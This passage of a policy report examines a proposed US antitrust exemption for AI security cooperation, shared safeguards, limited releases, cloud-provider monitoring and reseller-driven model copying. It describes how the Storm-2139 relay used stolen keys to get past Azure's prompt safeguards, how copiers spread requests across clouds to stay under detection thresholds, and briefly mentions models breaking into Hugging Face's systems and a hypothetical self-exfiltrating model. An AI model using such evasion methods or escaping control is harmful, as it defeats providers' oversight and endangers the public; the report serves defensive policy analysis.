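- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

The list leaves out much ordinary crime. The romance scam in Cambodia wouldn't qualify. The extortionist who wants to break into a hospital probably would, because he threatens public health, but a gang using the same methods against a small shop might not. Copying by Moonshot AI could qualify, but copying by a US start-up would qualify only if it created one of the other dangers, such as the spread of a model that helps people build weapons.

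The information exemption covers software, equipment, data and staff as well as warnings. Alder could therefore lend Birch an investigator. A company that receives help must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. For example, Birch might let only its security team open Alder's warning, and keep it from its sales team. Cloud providers could use the exemption too, because it isn't limited to AI developers.

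The bill does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The exclusion of boycotts could matter a great deal, because if five developers agree to ban a reseller that supplies companies that copy their models, a court might call the agreement a boycott and deny it protection. The developers could try to rely on the other exemption, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI, but it is unclear from the text whether a ban on one customer counts. The bill clearly protects conversations about how to counter distillation, but leaves some doubt about whether developers may jointly ban a customer, which is one of the most obvious ways to counter it.

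Excluding cost information could also cause trouble, because developers who want to share the expense of a safeguard, or pay a reluctant start-up to adopt one, need to know what it costs.

Under the exemption for joint limits, companies could agree to delay or restrict the release, use, development or training of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. They must first send the DOJ a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could apparently start the same day. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes advance notice as a condition of any coordinated action. The bill's text requires it only for joint limits, which is sensible because Alder couldn't notify the DOJ before every warning.

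The bill would keep the notices from the public by exempting them from freedom-of-information requests, and the government could use them only to decide whether to seek a court order and to pursue one. Some secrecy makes sense, since a notice may describe a dangerous flaw. But customers may never learn that their suppliers agreed to hold a product back, and the DOJ apparently couldn't share the description of the danger with the government's own AI testers.

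A company that is sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of security. "Exclusive" means that only an insubstantial part of the action can serve any other purpose. This test is hard to meet for distillation, because a developer that stops a copier protects its own sales as well as national security, and a plaintiff could argue that the sales were a substantial part of the reason. The 2015 Act requires only that the sharing be for cybersecurity purposes, so the newer bill may reassure companies' lawyers less than the law it imitates.

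The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the companies, either because they failed to prove their purpose or because the government showed that their action was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Suppose three US developers delay their models for six months, and the government argues that this would let a Chinese company take the lead. If the court found that the delay was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, it could end the delay even if the three had acted in good faith. But if the delay reduced those risks and cost customers a great deal of money, the government would have no ground under the bill for ending it.

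Felstead had suggested in March that any exemption for joint limits should be transparent, time-limited and open to review. The bill allows some court review, but it sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notices secret. It also has no rules on personal data, so anyone running a channel that relied on it would still have to write protections for innocent users.

### How far the bill has got

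The House bill has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsements from AI safety groups, software associations, the health sector's ISAC and Google. Google is the only large AI developer named in the release, so the list doesn't show how many of Google's rivals would use the exemption.

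The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Nothing further had happened by late August, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators had at one stage also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). No exemption has become law. If Congress doesn't pass one before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

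### The case against an exemption

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for permission to coordinate with rivals on a slower pace of development. A few days later, at Georgetown University, Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

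Ferguson is worried about combining safety rules with an exemption from competition law. Suppose new safety rules cost every developer $50 million a year. OpenAI can afford that, but a start-up might not, so fewer new companies enter the market. If the exemption also lets the large developers agree to release fewer models, their customers have nowhere else to go. Either measure alone leaves some competition, because without the rules a start-up could offer what the large companies hold back, and without the exemption the large companies would still have to compete with one another.

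In October the administration went further and called the companies' request "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. According to Law360, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The criticism therefore applies to joint delays, and much less to exchanging phishing addresses.

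Left-wing opponents of monopoly reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute call the request for an exemption a ruse. But they propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until Washington has better leadership.

Academic work supports part of this position. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a small oligopoly controls the technologies on which most AI products depend, and that rules set in advance would control it better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. On this view, companies that already have too much power shouldn't also decide together how fast everyone may develop AI. Ferguson would hardly accept such rules, since he sees new regulation as part of the danger. The critics agree that the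 companies shouldn't have an antitrust exemption, but disagree about who should slow AI down if it needs slowing.

The Chamber of Commerce, which represents US businesses, asked a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about an exemption. Most opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others doubted that Congress could write a sensible rule for a technology that changes so quickly. Agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Another opponent argued that developers' own incentives had already proved inadequate and that the government should regulate the companies directly. At least one panellist was willing to consider an exemption, because without clear rules companies might drift into collusion.

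The Chamber doesn't name the panellists or say how many there were, so the result isn't a survey of the profession. It asked them only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and they might have answered differently about sharing threat indicators.

### How well the arguments for the bill hold up

The Law Reform Institute developed a similar proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors, so it is partly defending its own work. It responds to those who prefer guidance mainly by arguing that guidance shows only how federal agencies intend to act and doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Guidance was not enough in cybersecurity, where companies still felt uncertain after the 2014 statement and Congress had to legislate.

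This reply is convincing for joint delays. One of the Chamber's own panellists thought that the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, the DOJ can promise not to sue, but only Congress can change what a judge must decide when a customer sues. Guidance would help much more with threat indicators, because sharing them is probably legal already and companies mainly need reassurance.

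The Institute also argues that some useful measures work only if competitors act together. A limited release, for example, won't delay copying for long if a rival sells an equally good model to everyone. Similarly, a company might want to give the government more than the 30 days of testing that a recent executive order asks for, but fear losing customers to rivals that allow only 30. These are collective action problems of the kind in Case B, but companies don't necessarily have to solve them privately, since a law could require the same delay or testing period of everyone. Felstead considers a binding legal duty the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring, though he doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

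The Institute thinks the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. This is more persuasive for information exchange than for joint limits, because the bill's explicit bans on price-fixing and boycotts apply only to the information exemption. For joint limits, customers would have to rely on the requirement that the limits serve only a security purpose, and on a government that is notified in secret and may have little time to react. A fixed maximum duration for joint limits, a short waiting period except in emergencies, and a public summary of each notice would address much of the criticism with little loss of security.

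Congress could also put the two exemptions in separate bills. Nearly all of the critics' arguments apply to joint delays, but few apply to sharing threat indicators. If both exemptions stay in the same bill, the dispute over slowing AI may hold up legal protection for sharing threat indicators, which hardly anyone opposes.

### Companies that also sell in Europe

A US exemption would not bind European authorities. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows exceptions for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and real competition remains. An exchange of threat indicators should meet these conditions fairly easily. A joint delay would be about as hard to justify as in the United States, because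 the companies would have to show that customers gain from not getting the product. Developers that agreed under the US bill to hold back a model worldwide would therefore need a separate legal justification in Europe.

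## Agreeing on common safeguards and release limits

When Alder warns Birch about a phishing group, Birch still decides for itself whom to ban. Other protections, such as biology filters and limits on releasing a dangerous model, work well only if the companies act alike. They can do so in several ways, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Form | What a company gives up | How others could check |
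|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Almost nothing, except the freedom to argue the opposite later | Compare the statement with what the company does and lobbies for |
| Common standard | The cost of the safeguard and some impatient customers | Audits and surprise tests |
| Coordinated disclosure of a flaw | Credit for publishing first | Sealed, dated records of who knew what |
| Limited release | Sales to everyone outside a vetted group | Try to buy the model, and ask who has it |
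| Agreed delay | Income, research time and perhaps its place in the market | Inspectors inside the company |

Competitors can do some of the checking themselves. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse, and this criticism is easier to believe because Anthropic also reported a result that favoured its competitor. But such tests cover only what a customer can access, so they wouldn't reveal that Birch had cut its monitoring staff or started training a new model.

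### What the joint statements bound anyone to do

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of 27 August, has more signatories than any of the year's other joint statements, but it contains the fewest obligations. The signatories ask AI developers for "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially for essential services that can't afford good security. They also ask developers to make AI agents traceable and to share what they learn about monitoring.

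TechInformed, which counted more than 150 signatories, points out that the letter has no deadlines or sums of money and doesn't specify which signatories will provide the help. A company could therefore sign it and change nothing without breaking its word. Some signatories used it to draw attention to products they already sold.

The letter does propose usable measures. It asks security companies to track how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether repairs work. Nobody has the job of collecting these figures, but any signatory could start. If OpenAI published the number of hospitals and water utilities it had helped each quarter, journalists would soon ask the other developers for theirs.

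Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed on 15 September that the company had been in safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Anthropic and Google didn't immediately comment. The three companies don't appear to have published any agreement since, so outsiders have no commitments to check.

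Two weeks later, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It is still closer to a common standard than the August letter, because a reporter can ask a company whether it has hired an outside auditor and get a yes or no answer.

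### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The large developers already have written safety policies, which could form the basis of a common standard. But several of these policies allow a company to do less if its competitors do less.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI set four conditions for doing so. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version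 seems to have appeared.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once had a similar clause, which let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. The current version (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", but the larger change came in February, when Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic recommends that developers of very capable models give a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. It will "strive to advance" such recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them alone. It does promise to keep at least its present level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

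The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Under its policy, OpenAI has to announce when it lowers a safeguard, so outsiders would at least know. Anthropic never promised to meet the industry-wide standard alone, so it can fall short of that standard without announcing anything, but its biology protections have a minimum level that does not depend on what competitors do.

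Such clauses are easiest to justify when a competitor's model is equally capable and has no working safeguards. If anyone can download that model, OpenAI's filters stop few determined attackers but still wrongly refuse honest customers. OpenAI is also more believable if it admits this in its policy in advance than if it makes an absolute promise it would abandon under pressure.

The clauses are unlikely to work as a threat against a careless competitor. In Case B, where each firm gains by not guarding, firms can keep one another guarding by threatening to stop too. But a weaker biology filter at OpenAI would mainly hurt the public, and the competitor would lose almost nothing.

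The first argument against allowing exceptions is that one leads to another. Suppose Alder blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests, Birch blocks 90%, and a third developer, Cedar, blocks 60%. Birch points to Cedar and lowers its figure to 65%. Alder then points to both and lowers its figure to 70%. Each still blocks more than any competitor it pointed to, and each can argue that attackers could already go to Cedar. But if the filters fail independently, the chance that an attacker who tries all three gets help rises from 49% to 73%. In practice the filters would often fail on the same requests, so the rise would be smaller. There would be no rise if Cedar already let through every request that the weakened filters let through.

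If Cedar later improves its filter to 90%, none of OpenAI's four conditions would require a company in Alder's position to restore its own. A better clause would also make companies strengthen their safeguards, for example by committing them to adopt, within 60 days, any safeguard that two competitors had shown to be effective and affordable.

The company also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, though it stands to gain from deciding that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework as a whole "isn’t much of a commitment". An outside evaluator could confirm the first and third conditions before any change, which would answer much of this criticism.

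OpenAI has recently been stricter than the clause requires. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards researchers easily got past. OpenAI might have used this as a reason to relax its own safeguards, but in September it restricted the strongest hacking abilities of its new model, Astra.

### Planning the response in advance

Even strict policies mostly describe what each company will do to prevent a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect what several companies should do together when prevention fails. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't yet improve itself. No company's policy explains how other companies would respond, so they might first discuss it seriously during the emergency.

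He also criticises the clauses on competitors. He thinks they have the right form, because they are public and specify how a company will respond to another's actions, but he describes Anthropic's old clause as "a relaxation of commitments rather than improving mitigation".

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps.

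Suppose one of the emergencies is a new jailbreak that gets past biology filters and is spreading online on a Saturday night. Alder plans to switch off detailed biology answers as soon as another developer confirms the problem. Birch has filed the same plan. Each would wait for the other, and attackers could use the jailbreak all weekend. Anyone who reads the two plans side by side can see this problem, and adding one sentence that requires the first company to notice a jailbreak to act first might fix it.

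The registry would work best where companies hold back because they doubt one another. It would do less to prevent free-riding, since a company can file an excellent plan and then ignore it. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies put up a bond and lose it if they don't act when the trigger in their plan occurs. Good plans could also bring rewards, such as access to public computing power or government contracts. He acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't or don't mean to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence.

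Nobody has tried the registry with AI developers. The bond would need somebody to rule on whether a trigger had occurred, and companies would dispute that ruling in the unclear cases that worry him most. But the simplest version needs only some scenarios, a few willing companies, a reviewer and regular exercises. The Frontier Model Forum's six members could run an exercise at a meeting.

### Keeping a shared discovery quiet

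Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other is on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details and take the credit.

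In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. The companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards without these weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

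This is the most substantial of the year's joint statements because it sets a date. Three days earlier, eight companies, including these two, backed the US government's call for a faster move to the new standards, but Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) sets no date for any of them. Outsiders can check part of the December promise by connecting to a company's public servers and seeing which encryption they offer, but they can't see its internal systems.

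The 2027 date was a fairly easy promise to make because each company protects itself by moving off the old cryptography, whatever the other does. Silence is different because either company could end it by publishing. Both had good reasons not to publish, since they still depend on the old cryptography and neither loses customers by staying quiet. The government also gave them a common place to report.

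The companies aren't disclosing exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how promptly they reported them. A company could write up its finding, publish only a hash of the document that day, and release the document once it was safe to do so. Anyone could then confirm that the text matched the hash and that the company had known by that date. The company might have known earlier, but this method would still settle disputes over credit and make it less tempting to publish first.

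If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third may find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones. The end of June 2027 is almost seven months after their statement, about the longest lag AISI estimated in July for open-weight models on hacking. That estimate doesn't cover mathematics, and the discoveries came from unreleased models, so the companies may have longer. But most organisations will take longer than Anthropic or OpenAI to replace their cryptography.

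### Limited release

In a limited release, a company gives a new model to a vetted group first and to the public later or never. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI later restricted the first release of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's Astra shows a less expensive way to limit a release. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed it as OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to sell the model widely but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI loses fewer sales this way than by withholding the whole model. Outsiders can also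 check more, because anyone with an ordinary account can test whether the restricted abilities are really unavailable.

Defenders benefit from a limited release only while attackers have nothing comparable. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software. Vetted software makers use it to repair 100 a month, and hospitals install each repair three months after it comes out. If attackers get no comparable model for six months, the makers will have repaired 600 flaws by then, and hospitals will have installed 300 of the repairs. If another company sells an equally good model to anyone after two months, the makers will have repaired 200 flaws by then, and hospitals will have installed none of the repairs.

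The first company could hold its model back for four more months, but attackers would use the other model. The company would lose sales and protect hardly anybody. The delay might even do harm, because a small security team outside the vetted group would have one fewer tool. The benefit of a head start depends on how much longer it lasts than the time users need to install repairs, so persuading hospitals to install them a month sooner helps as much as an extra month of restraint.

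The head start in 2026 was useful but uneven. The firms in Project Glasswing used it to disclose and repair many more flaws than before. About seven months after the project began, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was comparable to Mythos-class models. After that, limits on access to Mythos-class models mostly affected people who wanted a model better than Kimi.

Large firms gained most from those seven months. In the August letter, signatories were still asking governments to speed up trusted access for suppliers of essential services and to get defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local governments. A vetted group of the largest technology firms protects widely used software, but not the old or unusual systems that only a hospital's own staff would think to check.

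Anthropic and OpenAI chose these restrictions separately. If they wanted a common rule, a good first step would be to agree on who counts as trusted. An applicant whom Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, and if OpenAI checks less carefully, Anthropic's vetting achieves little. A shared vetting standard would also carry less legal risk than a shared release date, which would restrict output.

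### Whether one company's restraint draws in others

Competing developers have not agreed on a delay, but one of them has tried slowing down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), set out three steps for slowing AI progress. Anthropic committed to only the first, giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the third is for governments to coordinate worldwide.

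In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects other companies to follow. He describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. This seems plausible when adopting the practice is a small burden compared with losing good researchers. It is much less certain to work for a delay that could make a company lose its lead.

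The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI welcomed the September essay within days, and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended steps similar to his first one. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" together with government intervention. But the three developers had begun talks weeks before the essay. OpenAI also had its own reasons to support common rules, because it was under pressure after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

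In November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (reported in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

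Both judgements can be right. Anthropic gives up at least 42 days, and the world gains perhaps two or three days, because other developers keep working. The delay makes sense for Anthropic if better security is worth six weeks to the company, but how much it slows AI depends almost entirely on whether others join in. No competitor seems to have announced a matching delay in the first days of December, but it is too soon to count that against Amodei's theory.

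Anthropic also commits to less than it wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. That gap is what one would expect if a company can sustain a long wait only when its competitors wait too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which is weak evidence that investors didn't object.

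Critics doubt the theory for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that stays ahead to set an example also pushes its competitors to go faster. The strategy would then reduce risk only if Anthropic's example improved their safety by more than its speed worsened the race. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so even a delay by every American company wouldn't be enough without an international agreement.

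If other developers wanted to join, they would first have to agree on which work to pause. A competitor could postpone pre-training for six weeks, as Anthropic did, and spend the time on reinforcement learning, which also makes models more capable. A limit on the total computing power each company uses for training would be harder to get round, but outsiders can't see how a company uses its machines, though evaluators working inside it might. If the same evaluators worked at Alder and Birch, they could tell each company whether the other was keeping to the limit without revealing what the other was building.

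## Bringing in cloud providers and resellers

Evaluators working inside Alder and Birch could check how each company trains its models, but not what customers do with those models on a cloud provider's machines. Often only the cloud provider can see that, and how much it sees depends on which service it is selling.

### Three businesses in one company

The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent out computing power, sell other companies' models and develop their own.

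Suppose the extortionist who wants to break into a hospital rents a server and installs an open-weight model on it. The provider knows his account name, payment card and network address, and how many chips he uses for how long. It doesn't normally see his prompts, because they go to his own software, usually encrypted, and under his contract what he runs there is his own business. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware to encrypt a customer's work so that even the provider's staff can't read it. A provider can still notice a customer training a large model, because that keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, but an attack like the one AISI simulated costs too little for anyone to notice on a cloud bill.

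A provider that sells access to a model sees far more and, according to CNAS, has the same near-total view that a developer has of its own service. But the provider has usually promised its customers privacy, and its security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each have only some of the relevant information. Its contract with the developer may also not make clear which of them should stop a copying campaign.

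A cloud provider that sells its own models can see what any developer sees, and it has a stronger commercial reason to use that information than when it sells a rival's model.

The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, also limits when providers may disclose customers' messages and records. A provider may disclose them to protect its own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this exception covers sharing across an industry. An antitrust exemption alone wouldn't settle the question. CNAS wants official guidance confirming that companies may exchange account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts.

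### Who watches and who bans

The division of work differs between clouds, and even between two products on the same cloud.

| Service | Who looks for misuse | Can the developer read flagged requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google can share logs for some models with some developers |
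| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Azure (early 2025) | Microsoft | Microsoft described review only by its own staff |

Amazon's terms changed twice in 2026. In April, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review. AWS could share anonymised classifier statistics with AI developers, so Anthropic might have learned that hacking requests were rising on Bedrock, but not who was sending them.

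When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which wanted to keep them for 30 days and allow human review. Many customers had chosen AWS's Bedrock service because the model's developer never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected objections to the change. A German user called it a "deal breaker". A healthcare user asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract that US law requires before anyone handles patient data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that AWS had publicised the new model but hardly mentioned the setting that lets an organisation block the sharing.

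By autumn, AWS had taken over the reviewing. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS staff review the material inside AWS's systems, and that the old sharing setting no longer sends anything to a developer. This protects customers' secrets better, but Anthropic again can't compare a suspicious Bedrock account with the accounts on its own service, a gap it had tried to close.

Anthropic still decides which customers may use Claude on Bedrock without any retention. AWS says eligible customers have this exemption until 31 December 2026. After that, a programme AWS built with Anthropic is meant to let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control (AWS, 2026). Anthropic continues to apply its real-time filters and usage rules to exempt customers. But if someone steals an exempt customer's key, there will be no stored record to search for a pattern of misuse.

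When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder and asks for an explanation. It may suspend a customer who doesn't answer or won't comply. Anthropic can therefore ban the extortionist from its own service while he remains a Bedrock customer. The published terms contain nothing about either company telling the other whom it has banned.

Google Cloud uses its abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms, and it keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days. Google also controls billing, usage limits and data handling, as Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains. Unlike AWS, Google Cloud can share request logs for certain advanced models with some of the companies that supply them. In 2025, Google Cloud logged prompts to its own language models for abuse monitoring only from customers who didn't pay by invoice. Customers who pay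 by invoice tend to be established businesses that Google knows well, but a criminal using a key stolen from one of them would also have escaped the logging.

Microsoft described its monitoring of OpenAI's models on Azure in a court filing of February 2025. It stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and staff could read only what the system had flagged. Microsoft usually let customers explain themselves before suspending them, except in severe or repeated cases. Approved customers could have the monitoring switched off. Microsoft and Anthropic divide the work for Claude in Foundry, so cutting off a customer completely may require both companies to act.

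### How account networks use the gaps

Suppose a copier sends 1.2 million similar requests a month, and each company investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 500,000. If he used only one service, the company running it would catch him in the first month. If he divides the requests equally among Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, each receives 300,000, which is below the limit. If Anthropic bans his accounts on its own service anyway, he can move those requests to the other three, which then receive 400,000 each, still below the limit.

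Anthropic has found networks that work this way, with fraudulent accounts on its own service and on several clouds. It now sends technical indicators to cloud providers. The providers also need to send information back, but this needn't include anyone's conversations. Anthropic could give each cloud its software for recognising copying. The cloud would run it on its own machines and return only the number of matching requests and hashed payment details. Anthropic could then add up the traffic and see which accounts belong together, while the cloud kept the customers' names and prompts. For Foundry, where Anthropic already does the reviewing, it is more likely to lack Microsoft's billing records.

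### Resellers as a point of control

When a request arrives through a routing service such as OpenRouter, the developer may see only the service's account. OpenRouter knows which customer sent the request but, according to CNAS, has no obligation to share the customer's identity. It offers a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on, so it won't stop someone who wants to distil a model without permission.

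Developers have leverage over routing services like OpenRouter because these services would have little to sell without access to the leading models. In exchange for access, Anthropic could require a stable code for each end user. If "customer 4817" then sent 40,000 suspicious requests, Anthropic could block that customer without learning their name or cutting off everyone else. OpenRouter would keep the name in case the police asked for it. CNAS also wants US routing services to join an industry forum for exchanging signs of copying.

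Unauthorised resellers won't cooperate, because they are paid to hide their customers. CNAS traces three parts of their business. Two free programs, One-API and New-API, manage the keys and the billing. Rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, disguise where requests come from. Shops on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao sell the access, and the largest seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. The shops, payment services and server companies are better targets than the software, since a reseller who loses them also loses customers. Blocking the software would achieve little because anyone can copy it. Resellers also can't hide prompts from the developer or cloud provider that runs the model.

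A copier can avoid resellers by running routing software such as LiteLLM on his own machine, so no outside company holds the record that connects his accounts.

### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft has sued a group of resellers it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that thieves had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

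According to the complaint, the group offered a simple program for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A relay server attached a stolen key to each request and sent the request to Azure. The program was designed to stop Azure from rewriting prompts, and it showed users when a filter had rejected one, which helped them learn what would get through. Users made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

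The relay sent its traffic through the network company Cloudflare and saved the pictures at an Amazon address in Virginia. Microsoft could see the keys and the prompts, but Amazon was only renting out a machine and probably had little reason to be suspicious. Some defendants had versions of the relay for other companies' services, and teiss reports signs that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

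In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a hacking-as-a-service operation that bypassed AI safety measures. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* describes how Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. The court also let Microsoft gather evidence earlier than usual in a lawsuit and have evidence preserved where the group had kept its infrastructure. A company that can't see a reseller's records through any sharing arrangement can sometimes get them by suing, but Microsoft took about five months to sue after it discovered the operation.

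After the seizure, some members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the company had identified two more people in the United States, whose names it withheld because of possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

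No arrest or final judgment seems to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the court order with cutting off the group's income but mentions no arrests. The same list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other groups, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any here. The lawsuit shut down a service and exposed its operators, but there is no public evidence on how many of its users found another reseller.

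Stricter identity checks at sign-up would hardly have helped, because the stolen keys belonged to real companies that had already met the eligibility rules for Azure's OpenAI service. Microsoft needed to notice that a firm in Pennsylvania had suddenly begun requesting celebrity pictures through an unfamiliar relay. Short-lived keys, or keys that work only from a customer's own network, would also have made theft less useful.

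### Know-your-customer checks for computing
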